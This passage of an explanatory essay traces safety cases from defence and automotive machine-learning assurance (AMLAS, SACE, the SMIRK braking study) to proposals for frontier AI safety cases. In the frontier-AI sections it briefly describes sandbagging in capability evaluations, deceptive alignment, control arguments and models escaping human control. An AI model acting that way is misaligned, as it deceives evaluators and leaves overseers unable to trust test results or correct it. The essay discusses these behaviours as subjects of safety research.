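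Detailed guidance is already being added to the goals, as happened with SW01. In November 2026, the UN working group on automated vehicles submitted a document on how to apply both sets of rules, including how to structure a safety case and what evidence to provide. The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, is updating its voluntary guidance and may include a chapter on safety cases. It is taking comments until July 2027.

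According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan has also asked the UN group to consider cars in which a single AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding what to do. It is hard to tell how such a model reaches its decisions or to find the cause of an accident. The car's maker could not easily divide its claim about pedestrians into separate claims about detecting them and deciding to brake. If the car hit a road worker, its engineers might not be able to tell whether the model had failed to detect the worker or had detected them and driven on.

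## How do AMLAS and SACE build a safety argument for machine learning?

Even a neural network with one narrow job, such as finding pedestrians in camera images, is hard to check against its requirements. In ordinary software, a reviewer can trace a requirement to brake for a pedestrian to particular lines of code. A neural network is a large set of numbers that a training program has adjusted until the network gives mostly correct answers for a set of example images. None of these numbers stands for a pedestrian, and changing one may alter the answers for thousands of images.

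Engineers cannot trace a requirement through a machine learning component down to the code, which York's 2009 guidance expected them to do. The Ministry of Defence accepts this in its notes to Issue 8 of Def Stan 00-56. When a contractor cannot trace a requirement into a machine learning component, it must preserve the requirement's intent and provide "alternative arguments" about how the system implements it. The contractor must also keep enough information for somebody else to review and repeat the safety work. This is harder with large, fast-changing data sets, so the Ministry advises contractors to plan for it early.

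The notes do not specify what an alternative argument should contain. The Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2021), the current edition of the software standard 00-055, does not specify this either. The Ministry wanted the standard to apply to every technology but doubted this was fully achievable. For a technology it does not cover, the contractor has to propose a way to make up the shortfall and get the project's safety committee to agree. A contractor with a neural network still needs a method for building the argument, and York had published one five months before the standard.

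### The six stages of AMLAS

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) mainly for offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples and stops learning before anyone uses it. Their *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) divides the method into six stages, each ending with an outline argument in Goal Structuring Notation. Engineers fill in these outlines with details of their own system, and the completed outlines form the safety case for the machine learning component.

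| Stage | What goes in | What it produces | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets these requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements | Measurable requirements for the model, and a check that they are valid | The measurable requirements keep the original intent, and the model meets them |
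| 3. Data | The model's requirements | Data requirements, three data sets and a log of how engineers made them | The data are good enough to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Learning | The model's requirements; development and internal test data | A model, a development log and test results | The development was sound, and the model passes the internal tests |
| 5. Verification | The model, its requirements and unseen data | Test results, any mathematical proofs and a log | The model meets each requirement on data its developers never saw |
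| 6. Deployment | The model, system safety requirements and realistic scenarios | Integration test results and a log of likely errors | The component still meets its safety requirements in the finished system |

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied all six stages of AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. They believed this was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people who had not written it, and published the software and the safety case.

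SMIRK's radar detects objects ahead of the car. If the car is less than four seconds from hitting one, a neural network classifies the object in the camera image as a pedestrian or not. A "safety cage" then rejects images that look unlike the training data, which should stop the car from braking for a traffic cone. The car brakes if the network detects a pedestrian and the safety cage accepts the image.

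### From a hazard to a number

In the scoping stage, engineers decide what the component must do for the system to be safe, and where it must do it. SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team limited SMIRK to single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The team identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian and "ghost braking", which is braking for no good reason. The driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian but can do almost nothing about ghost braking.

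The scoping argument rests on the explicit assumption that the engineers responsible for the whole system have identified the right safety requirements. If those engineers have missed a hazard, the team can complete the other five stages perfectly and still produce an unsafe component.

The next stage turns the requirements into numerical targets that can be tested. AMLAS calls for requirements on both performance, such as how often the model is right, and robustness, meaning how well it performs when conditions vary. SMIRK had to detect pedestrians within 80 m with 93% accuracy and miss no more than 7% of those within 50 m, whatever their size, appearance or upright pose. The 80 m range makes sense because a car at 70 km/h covers about 78 m in four seconds.

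The 93% figure has a weaker basis. Borg and colleagues took it from the AMLAS guidance, where it was only an example requirement, and then checked by testing that it was suitable for SMIRK. Tests can show that a model reaches 93%, but somebody still has to explain why 93% is safe. Birch and colleagues had found the same kind of gap in car companies' safety cases.

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe a better way to set such a limit, using a stop-sign detector as an example. Engineers first decide how many signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. If the car may miss one sign and passes 50 in that distance (both numbers are invented), it may miss one sign in 50. The camera takes many images of each sign, so the engineers can then work out how many of those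 images the detector must get right. Paterson and colleagues set the requirement at 95% of the images in which a stop sign is within 80 m, but they do not show the calculation.

### Images in place of a specification

In machine learning, example images define much of the intended behaviour that a detailed specification would define in ordinary software. AMLAS requires the data to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.

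For SMIRK, relevant images matched the car's camera and the roads it would use. Completeness meant including pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 m, from standing still to running at 15 km/h, with some partly hidden. Accuracy depended on labels that marked each pedestrian's position correctly, which was easy because the simulator held those positions. People have to label real images, and they make mistakes. Hawkins and colleagues mention a study of eye disease in which the same model made 30% fewer errors after specialists resolved their disagreements about the labels instead of taking a majority vote.

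Balance means having enough examples of each kind. Hawkins and colleagues warn about a DeepMind model for detecting kidney failure that was trained mostly on data from male patients (93.6%). The SMIRK team started from Swedish figures for pedestrian deaths, of which men make up 57% and women 31%. It then raised the share of women to reduce possible bias, so its data set was 50% men, 37.5% women, and the rest children and young people. The data set had no girls or female road workers because the simulator had none.

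Completeness is usually the hardest to achieve, because each added condition multiplies the number of combinations to cover. In an example from the guidance, a road sign detector has to handle 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. Even 100,000 images would average only about six per combination, and in practice some combinations would have none. The team has to find these gaps and explain why they do not make the system unsafe.

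Engineers divide the data into three sets. Developers train the model on the first and use the second to compare candidate models. They never see the third, the verification data. If they did, they might fix the model for those particular images without correcting the general weakness. The people who collect this data try to find realistic situations in which the model will fail. The SMIRK team kept all its images of children for this set.

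### Training and verification

A model can fit its training examples too closely and do badly on new ones. Developers also have to choose between models with different faults, since one that misses fewer pedestrians may raise more false alarms. AMLAS requires them to record their reasons for these choices in a development log.

In the internal tests, SMIRK's network missed very few pedestrians but produced false detections in 0.42% of images, four times the limit. Most of these were cones and spheres mistaken for pedestrians. Adding the safety cage cut the rate to 0.012%.

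The team then verified the model on about 209,000 new images, with these results:

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

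These percentages are of all the images, including those with no pedestrian. With the safety cage, SMIRK detected about 98% of the pedestrians within 80 m.

Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements, but the last row of the table casts doubt on this. The written requirement allows two or more misses in only 1% of sequences, whereas the team tested against a limit of 3%. The result was 2.3%, which is within the limit they tested against but above the one in the requirement. One of the limits may be a misprint, but a reviewer would need to know which.

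The safety cage also increased the number of pedestrians SMIRK missed within 50 m from 165 to 2,927. Of the 2,762 extra misses, 2,546 were images of men and only 13 were images of women, although the data contained almost equal numbers of each. The overall miss rate does not show this difference, and the figures do not explain why the cage rejected so many men. SMIRK also missed 22% of partly hidden pedestrians, but these made up only about 0.5% of the images, so they hardly affected the overall rate.

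Engineers can also use mathematical proof. For example, they may be able to prove that the network's answer for a certain image stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a given amount. Hawkins and colleagues point out that such a proof is little evidence of whether the network can cope with rain.

For the stop sign detector, Paterson and colleagues suggest representing fog as a single adjustable level. In their example, the detector meets its requirement up to a level of 0.5, so the engineers must show that fog on the car's roads will not normally be thicker than that. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that proof techniques cannot yet handle networks as large as those in many industrial products.

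### Putting the model in the car

The last stage tests whether the whole system is still safe with the model installed. The SMIRK team ran 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian, and the car started braking at the first opportunity in all of them. It avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 15 m away, and the car had slowed from 40 to 11 km/h when it hit them. In the other, the pedestrian started 20 m away and ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, which had hardly slowed before the impact. The car never braked for a cone or any other simple object.

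AMLAS also requires engineers to predict the model's errors and design the system to tolerate them. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that is right only 80% of the time, so the car uses the majority result from a series of images. If the errors were independent, the majority result from five images would be wrong about 6% of the time instead of 20%.

The SMIRK results suggest that the real benefit may be smaller. With the safety cage, SMIRK missed about 2% of the pedestrians within 80 m. If these misses had been independent, about 0.4% of the five-image sequences would have contained two or more misses. The actual figure was 2.3%, nearly six times as high, so the misses tended to cluster. The cause of a miss in one image is often still present a tenth of a second later.

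Installing a model can also make it less accurate, because the small computer in a car may need a compressed version that stores the network's numbers less precisely. Paterson and colleagues therefore want the team to repeat the verification on the car's own hardware. Their 2025 version of AMLAS adds separate steps for recording and checking the developers' assumptions about the hardware.

### SACE and the rest of the system

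In the collision at 58 km/h, SMIRK detected the pedestrian as early as it could, so a better detector would not have helped. The engineers would have had to change something else, such as the car's speed, or argue that a pedestrian is very unlikely to appear so close. AMLAS leaves such questions to the safety case for the whole system.

SACE is York's companion method for building that larger safety case. Its full title is *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments*, and Hawkins, McDermid, Habli and three others published it in 2022.

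The two methods meet at the scoping stage of AMLAS. The argument about the whole vehicle determines what the detector has to do, and the AMLAS safety case supports the claim that the detector does it. The rest of the larger argument has to cover the radar, the brakes and the driver, and show that the detector's requirements were the right ones, which AMLAS only assumes. If the detector's team discovers a new kind of error, it tells the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, who may have to reassess a hazard and change the requirements.

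The larger argument can also let engineers set less strict requirements for the detector, for example if a separate system without machine learning could stop the car.

Other researchers have started to extend SACE. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) proposes an addition to its eighth stage, which covers verification. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue that existing safety processes still apply to autonomous systems, but that engineers need extra methods, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions.

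### Risk, counter-evidence and the debt to 00-56

In AMLAS, risk mainly affects the requirements, which set stricter limits on more dangerous errors. For example, reading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is worse than reading it as 30 mph, so a single accuracy figure for all signs would not be enough. AMLAS has no scale like the car industry's A to D grades.

Risk also affects who does the verification. According to Hawkins and colleagues, verification should be independent of development to a degree "proportionate to the criticality" of the model. For a less critical model, using data from a different source may be enough, while a more critical one may need a separate team or organisation. The guidance does not define these levels of criticality, so a company has to judge how much independence is enough, just as it has to judge what "commensurate" means in 00-56.

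AMLAS is stronger on counter-evidence. Unlike Issue 8 of 00-56, it assigns someone to look for it, since the verification data should test the model "to breaking point". The engineers then record the model's known and likely errors in a log for the people designing the rest of the system. The SMIRK log includes the weakness with partly hidden pedestrians. But the argument outlines contain only claims to be supported and have no standard place for defeaters.

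The 2021 guidance draws most clearly on the defence standard in its definition of a safety case, which it quotes from the 2017 issue of 00-56. The 2025 paper instead uses Kelly's description, and cites the 2007 issue of 00-56 only as an example of the use of safety cases in defence.

The structure of AMLAS draws more on York's earlier work. It does not name the 4+1 principles, but its stages on requirements and verification cover much of the same material, and Hawkins and Habli helped write both. Two people from Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, reviewed a draft of AMLAS, as did Rivett, who had by then retired from Jaguar Land Rover.

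### Where people have used AMLAS

Paterson and colleagues describe several other applications. Hawkins and three colleagues used the whole method for a satellite system that detects wildfires. They built the argument around two hazards, missing a real fire and reporting a false one, and explained how each stage helped control them.

Festor and colleagues applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. The first two stages were the hardest, because the right treatment for sepsis is often uncertain. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe and how the model might lead to them.

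A system that helps diagnose prostate cancer is in clinical use as well as trials. During deployment, the team discovered hazards the original analysis had missed. In one, the system correctly identified a cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue. A test that counted only correct diagnoses would have recorded this as a success. The team went back to the hazard analysis behind the first stage.

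AMLAS has also contributed to guidance from Dstl and the English National Health Service, and to work on ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles.

These examples show that people can use AMLAS in very different fields and that it sometimes leads to useful discoveries, but not that it makes products safer than another method would. Paterson and colleagues claim only "some evidence of applicability" and are carrying out more case studies. SMIRK is especially valuable as an independent application, because most of the published ones involved York researchers.

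### Objections and replies

One objection is the amount of work. SMIRK had to handle at most one pedestrian on an empty country road in good weather, and Borg and colleagues still produced a large safety case. AMLAS calls for 34 items of evidence and documentation, and a detector for city streets would need far more data and analysis to complete them. A company could reuse some of this work in its next product, but only after checking that the old assumptions still hold.

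AMLAS also depends on engineers writing down everything the component must do. They have to think of, and write requirements for, even the things a human driver knows without being told, such as that a child may follow a ball into the road. Hawkins and colleagues accept that it is very hard to write complete requirements for a system that operates in the open world. They suggest involving domain experts, testing the requirements in simulation, and returning to earlier stages when a problem appears. This should help, but a team can only fix the omissions that someone notices.

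Willers and colleagues, discussed by Borg and colleagues, argue that accuracy figures alone cannot establish safety. The SMIRK team agreed that testing the model by itself was not enough and, partly for that reason, also tested the whole braking system. But it ran those tests in the simulator that had produced the training images. If the simulator makes pedestrians look unrealistic, the network could pass every test and still fail on a real road.

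Conditions may also change after verification. A city might introduce a new type of scooter, or a hospital might buy a different scanner. Paterson and colleagues propose two kinds of monitoring. The running system should check the component's performance against the safety requirements and switch to a backup if necessary, while people look for wider changes that could make the requirements themselves out of date. The first kind is difficult because a car that has missed a pedestrian usually cannot detect the error. They list monitoring among the open questions and plan to extend AMLAS to provide assurance throughout a system's life.

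Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, fits AMLAS less well because there may be no fixed set of labelled examples to check, and the model's actions can change the situations it faces next. The 2021 guidance suggested that its advice on requirements and data could still be useful, and the AI Clinician, which uses reinforcement learning, supports this. But in 2025 Paterson and colleagues still listed adapting AMLAS to reinforcement learning as future work.

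AMLAS suits general-purpose models less well. Paterson and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with traditional machine learning, not generative AI such as large language models. AMLAS starts from a component with a known task in a known environment, and its tests usually need a right answer for each input. A chatbot may give medical advice to one person and write software for the next, and many of its answers are neither simply right nor wrong. York's later BIG Argument is a broader approach to AI safety cases.

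### Back to defence

In November 2024, the Ministry of Defence issued version 1.1 of JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, its directive on the use of AI. In the cover note, the ministry says it wants to adopt AI quickly but must also assure its staff, Parliament and the public that it is doing so safely and responsibly. It has since called the directive its principal policy framework for adopting AI.

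According to AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*, a summary in a database of AI policies, the Ministry's AI must comply with national and international law and with five principles: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The directive also covers safety and assurance, and applies mainly to the Ministry, while 00-56 sets requirements for contractors. A project that buys a system with a neural network may therefore have to satisfy both.

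The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, has dealt with the safety problem more directly. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems* (2024) gives guidance on AI that can directly affect an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. A later notice, *MAA RN 2025 04* (2025), adopts JSP 936's definition of AI and returns to traceability. It warns that AI differs from traditional software in its low-level requirements and how engineers verify them, which may create risks that are hard to quantify in the system's safety case.

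The Authority says it cannot yet prescribe a solution "without architectural mitigation", that is, without designing the rest of the system to limit the harm the AI could do. SMIRK's safety cage is a small example. The cage caused errors of its own, so a contractor that adds such a safeguard needs evidence about the safeguard as well as the network.

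## What have proposals for frontier AI safety cases taken from this tradition, and what have they left out?

The SMIRK team could begin its safety case with a pedestrian, a country road and a speed limit. A company that releases a general-purpose AI model has no such starting point, because it doesn't know what users will ask the model to do. Since 2024, researchers have nevertheless proposed that frontier AI developers write safety cases. These proposals mostly concern catastrophes, such as a model helping a terrorist make a biological weapon or escaping human control.

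### Where the definitions came from

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues published one of the first detailed proposals, *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, in March 2024. They introduced the safety case as a method that six UK industries already used, citing a 2016 review whose authors included Habli and Kelly of York. They drew their diagrams in GSN and modelled their procedure on failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an established technique in which engineers list how each part of a system could fail and work out what would happen.

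Under this procedure, a developer first describes the deployment setting and everything it wants to deploy there, including the supporting software and staff. It then states which outcomes would be unacceptable and justifies its assumptions, for example that nobody can steal the model. Finally, it divides the whole into subsystems and assesses the risk from each one alone and from several acting together.

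*Safety cases for frontier AI*, published seven months later by Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) of the Centre for the Governance of AI, draws more clearly on the defence standard. It cites the 2007 edition of Def Stan 00-56 for its definition of a safety case, in which the argument and evidence must show that a system is safe enough "in a given operational context". The definition omits the standard's word "compelling" and its reference to a given application.

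Buhl and colleagues deliberately left out the application. They explain that a frontier AI safety case need not be limited to a particular use, because developers will often release a model to many people who can use it as they like. This makes the claim much harder to support, since a developer would have to argue that its model is safe for nearly every use. That would be hard even for an object as simple as the house brick in Kelly's example.

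*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) still ties a safety case to a specific application. It attributes to 00-56 the words "acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment", which differ from the wording of the 2007 edition. It also attributes to the standard the phrase "clear, comprehensive and defensible argument", which Kelly had used in 2003, so even at York the standard's wording and Kelly's had become mixed.

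The proposals differ in what else they cite. Buhl and colleagues cite UL 4600, Waymo's work on safety cases and a book by Koopman, but neither AMLAS nor Assurance 2.0. They follow Koopman in asking developers to keep measuring whatever the safety case depends on. These measurements are essentially safety performance indicators under another name. For example, if the argument depends on a model refusing a certain share of harmful requests, the developer should check the actual share after release.

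York's BIG Argument builds directly on AMLAS and SACE, and cites both the SMIRK safety case and Koopman's work on UL 4600. The template by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk draws more on Adelard's work. They name Bloomfield's 2021 templates for autonomous systems as an influence and thank him for his comments. Their review of earlier work includes a paper by Bloomfield and Rushby on using simpler systems to safeguard AI, but does not mention Assurance 2.0 by name.

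### Why won't the robber steal the diamond?

Clymer and colleagues sort arguments for a model's safety into four types. The model may be too weak to cause a catastrophe (inability), restrictions may prevent it from causing one (control), or it may reliably behave well (trustworthiness). Or another AI system that has earned people's trust may vouch for the model's safety (deference).

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to start by arguing that their models lacked dangerous abilities, and to rely more on other arguments as models became more powerful. Developers can test for these abilities with existing methods, and the evidence of inability can be strong if a model falls far short of them. But Clymer and colleagues thought that a model able to automate half of all mental work, measured by economic value, would probably have some dangerous abilities. Buhl and colleagues also expected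 inability arguments to become less useful. The strongest models of late 2026 can find and exploit serious software flaws, so their developers already need another argument for cyber risk.

A safety case also needs a standard of "safe enough". Buhl and colleagues give the example of a yearly probability below one in 10 million that the model causes an event that kills at least 1,000 people. No test could show this directly, because by the calculation used for the radar processor, 95% confidence would require 30 million years without such an event. Goemans and colleagues preferred a qualitative standard, "no unacceptable risk", because they thought a number would suggest a precision that nobody could yet achieve.

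Clymer and colleagues want stricter probability limits for worse outcomes, and they illustrate the idea with a risk table from aviation. This resembles the defence standard's principle of proportionality, except that it concerns how much risk is acceptable rather than how much evidence a developer needs.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) has a longer list of argument types, including comparisons with other systems and arguments that a system is safe because its developer followed recognised standards. Buhl and colleagues would not accept compliance alone, because a safety case has to show that the system is safe enough, and a system can comply with a standard and still be dangerous.

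### The cyber template, claim by claim

*Safety case template for frontier AI* gives a detailed example of an inability argument. It was written by Goemans and colleagues from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK government's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. They used Adelard's claims-arguments-evidence notation because they found it simpler than GSN.

The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable risk. It rests on separate claims about dangers including cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Another claim is that this list is complete and the combined risk is acceptable. Goemans and colleagues develop only the claim about cyberattacks and leave the others to a future, complete safety case.

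They divide cyberattacks into known and novel kinds. For known kinds, the developer describes who might attack, how, and what the target would be. In one example, a "technical non-expert", who ranks below an apprentice in cybersecurity, uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer concentrates on the easiest attacks, assuming that a model that cannot help with these cannot help with harder ones. That assumption is reasonable for people, but AI models can fail at easy tasks and succeed at harder ones.

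Testing the model on real infrastructure would be dangerous, so evaluators use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player must exploit a flaw to find a hidden string of characters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that technical non-experts solve 5 of 50 exercises by themselves and apprentices solve 20. If the non-experts solve 9 with the model, it has helped them, but they are still far below the apprentices. This supports the claim that the model does not raise a non-expert to an apprentice's level.

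The result is useful only if the exercises resemble real attacks, the participants try as hard as real attackers would, and the evaluators bring out the model's full ability. A model may score below its ability because the evaluators wrote poor instructions or failed to give it useful tools. It may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. One check is to train the model on successful solutions and test it again, which should reveal a hidden ability.

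Goemans and colleagues make these conditions into claims, and list defeaters for many of them:

| Claim | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|
| The developer will catch novel attacks in time | Harm may spread faster than anyone can respond |
| The developer has chosen the right known attacks to study | Governments may keep some methods of attack secret |
| The exercises and pass marks predict real ability | Evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model does badly |
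| The evaluators have brought out the model's full ability | A hostile state may have better training data than the evaluators |

The template therefore includes a search for counter-evidence, but it does not resolve most of these doubts. One remedy suggested in the template is to set the pass mark low enough that the model would still be safe if it were somewhat more capable than the tests showed.

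The template also applies the idea of proportionate evidence. Evaluators can make a limited effort to bring out the model's abilities when the imagined attacker is less skilled, but they need the best available techniques when the attacker is an expert. A developer that plans to let anyone download the model needs a more cautious argument, because it cannot take the model back.

### A claim without an argument

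The developer cannot choose exercises for novel attacks in advance because nobody knows what the attacks will be. To support its claim about these attacks (C2.2), the template requires evidence that the developer monitors the model and the wider threat, has a procedure for revising the safety case, and has an emergency procedure for taking the model offline.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York object that this claim is supported directly by evidence, with no argument connecting them. They are right about the structure, because the diagram has no step explaining why the three kinds of evidence together make the risk acceptable, although Goemans and colleagues do describe what each kind should contain.

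The missing step matters because the claim can be false even when the monitoring and both procedures work. Suppose a developer notices a novel attack after three days and takes the model offline an hour later. If the attack does its damage in one day, that response is too late. An explicit argument would have needed a claim that the developer can respond faster than the harm can spread, and a reviewer could have asked for evidence of that. Goemans and colleagues mention the same problem, but as a defeater that they leave for a complete safety case to answer.

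Feakins and colleagues' own example also has goals that rest directly on evidence, which GSN allows at the bottom of an argument. Their objection is therefore strongest against claims as broad as C2.2. The test record alone may be enough to support a claim that a model scored 9 out of 50.

### York's whole-system approach

The AI Security Institute made safety cases a research subject in 2024 and has since helped produce several more sketches and examples, including *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving. In debate, AI systems argue against each other before a judge, which is meant to make it harder for a dishonest system to win. The sketch cites the same Adelard work on the steps of an argument as the cyber template does, so Adelard's influence continued at the Institute.

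Habli and colleagues call this kind of work essential but think it leaves a large gap. The work mostly examines what a model can do in isolation and whether somebody could misuse it to cause a catastrophe. A hospital that builds a general-purpose model into a medical assistant also has to worry about wrong doses and about doctors who trust the assistant too much.

"The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases" proposes an alternative that is meant to be balanced, integrated and grounded, hence the acronym. It has separate arguments about ethics, the whole system, and the AI models inside that system. The ethical argument sits at the top, and the others support it.

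The ethical argument covers who benefits from the system, who bears the risk, and whether people keep enough control over their own lives. Habli and colleagues give the example of a robot that helps people with limited mobility dress at home. The robot has to monitor users who may be partly undressed, so its designers must weigh safety against privacy. Test scores don't settle such questions, but a developer can record the decision and who agreed to it.

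The argument about the whole system uses SACE. For the satellite that detects wildfires, it produces requirements to report a fire within three hours of its start, to identify 95% of the active fires in its images, and to raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. The argument that the neural network meets its share of these requirements then uses AMLAS. Each technical test can therefore be traced to an identified danger in the world outside the model.

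Researchers at York had no ready-made method for general-purpose models. For these, Habli and colleagues suggest evidence from capability tests, independent audits and attempts to break the model's safeguards, and they point to templates that other researchers had begun to publish. The BIG Argument is partly a way to fit frontier AI safety cases into a larger argument that the York researchers already knew how to make.

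Habli and colleagues also argue that a model cannot cause harm on its own. If it explains how to make a biological weapon, somebody still needs the intention and materials to make one. A safety case should therefore separate what the model knows from what people can do with it. A model that works as an agent can do more by itself, but only with the tools and access somebody gives it. The argument about the whole system should cover those tools and that access.

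### Building the case too late

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* takes this criticism further. Feakins, Habli and a third author released the paper in March 2026 and published it in a conference's proceedings that July. Habli also co-wrote the 2016 review that Clymer and colleagues had relied on.

Critics argue that frontier AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in dangerous industries, but leave out much of what those industries do. If the new safety cases omit these older methods, the industries' record is no reason to expect the cases to work.

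They say the biggest omission is most of the system's life cycle. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. In much of the work on frontier AI, the developer trains a model, tests it, and argues that it is safe to release because the tests found no sufficiently serious problems. A through-life safety case would also cover decisions such as whether to remove text about biological weapons from the training data or adopt a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

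This criticism is fair to the cyber template and to Clymer and colleagues, who concentrate on deployment and say only that developers could adapt their method to decisions about training. It is less fair to Buhl and colleagues, who advise developers to sketch the safety argument when they plan a training run, use the sketch to choose safeguards, and update it after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this advice but consider it brief.

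*Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (2025), by Hilton and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, proposed dividing the work into stages, with a separate safety case for pretraining, when a model learns from a very large body of text. Feakins and colleagues object that the stages affect each other and that separate cases could hide this. But a company has to decide whether to start training before it has a model to test, so it needs some argument by then. Under York's own 2009 guidance, managers were to judge a safety case several times during development. The stages would cause little trouble if each new case addressed the assumptions and unresolved doubts of the one before.

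Later accounts of the safety case can also leave out part of the original idea. A 2025 paper by Bowen and others states that, under the Ministry of Defence's 1997 standards, safety evaluations need only confirm a single compelling safety case, after which testing can stop. Feakins and colleagues criticise this account, and the Ministry actually expects contractors to keep a safety case up to date until the equipment leaves service.

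### Which dangers, and who looks for them?

An engineer following Def Stan 00-56 starts by describing the system and looking for its hazards, whereas frontier AI developers tend to start from a short list of dangerous abilities. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that the developers' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways of identifying risks, but describe no systematic method. He argues that a safety case built on such a list cannot give high assurance, because nobody can be confident that the list is complete.

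Mylius recommends systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Leveson helped to develop. Engineers using it identify everyone and everything that controls part of a system, such as a safety team that can shut a model down. They then ask what would happen if each control action came too late, lasted too long, was wrong or never came. Leveson is one of the best-known critics of safety cases, but her method could help people writing them find dangers they would otherwise overlook.

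STPA may require only modest effort. Mylius describes a trial at Google in which two engineers applied it part-time for five months and found defects; finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But the trial concerned the reliability of an online service, and a frontier model has far more possible uses. Goemans and colleagues mention STPA and FMEA as ways to show that a list of risks is complete, but carry out neither.

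Feakins and colleagues also want clearer definitions. A developer might train a model towards a goal that differs slightly from the intended one. Some researchers would count this as a safety problem only if it could cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. Traditional safety engineers would call it a hazard if it could cause any harm, and would then assess how likely and severe that harm would be. A developer who took this approach would record the small problem too, and might discover that it becomes serious in a more powerful model.

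The proposals are less convincing about extreme risks. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model has even a tiny chance of causing human extinction, the severity appears to be infinite, and they suggest using the ALARP principle to deal with this. But ALARP involves comparing the cost of each safeguard with its benefit. If the harm is infinite, any reduction in its probability has infinite value, so no safeguard is too expensive. Someone would first have to decide how much risk of extinction is tolerable, and ALARP provides no way to decide that.

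### Are "risk cases" a rejected idea?

Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators should read a "risk case" alongside each safety case, much as a court hears both sides in a trial. Outside experts would write the risk case, setting out how the AI system could cause a catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues were responding to Leveson's concern that reviewers may not notice what a safety case leaves out. The *International AI Safety Report* later cited the recommendation.

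Feakins and colleagues reply that the Ministry of Defence and others had already considered and rejected risk cases. They add that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them.

The idea of renaming safety cases came from Haddon-Cave, after the loss of the Nimrod. In a statement of December 2009, he welcomed the Ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including "a new approach to Safety Cases". If the Ministry ever adopted the new name, it did not keep it, since the current defence standard and the 2024 procedure both use the term "safety case".

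But the two proposals share little except the name. Haddon-Cave wanted the people responsible for an aircraft to write a better document with a different title. Clymer and colleagues want different people to write a second document that finds fault with the first. The Ministry's rejection of Haddon-Cave's proposal is therefore weak evidence against theirs, which is closer to the independent checks in the nuclear industry. In practice, it is difficult to find outside experts who know enough about a secret model to challenge the company that built it. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators could pay for such groups.

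Feakins and colleagues also object to Clymer and colleagues' suggestion to turn the arguments in safety cases into fixed rules where possible. They say this would remove the flexibility that justifies safety cases. However, the older industries have often moved in this direction, as the Civil Aviation Authority did with SW01 and the Ministry of Defence with its software standard. Buhl and colleagues similarly propose safety cases for the newest AI models and fixed rules for older kinds that people understand better.

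### The critics' own example

To illustrate what they want, Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety case in GSN. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to a catastrophe. They consider two of the many possible causes, dangerous CBRN capabilities and deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during testing because it is waiting for a chance to pursue a different aim.

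For each event, the argument covers what the developer does during development, at deployment and afterwards, with separate goals and evidence for each stage. Markers on the diagram show where a claim needs a separate argument about how much confidence it deserves, an idea York developed for defence software.

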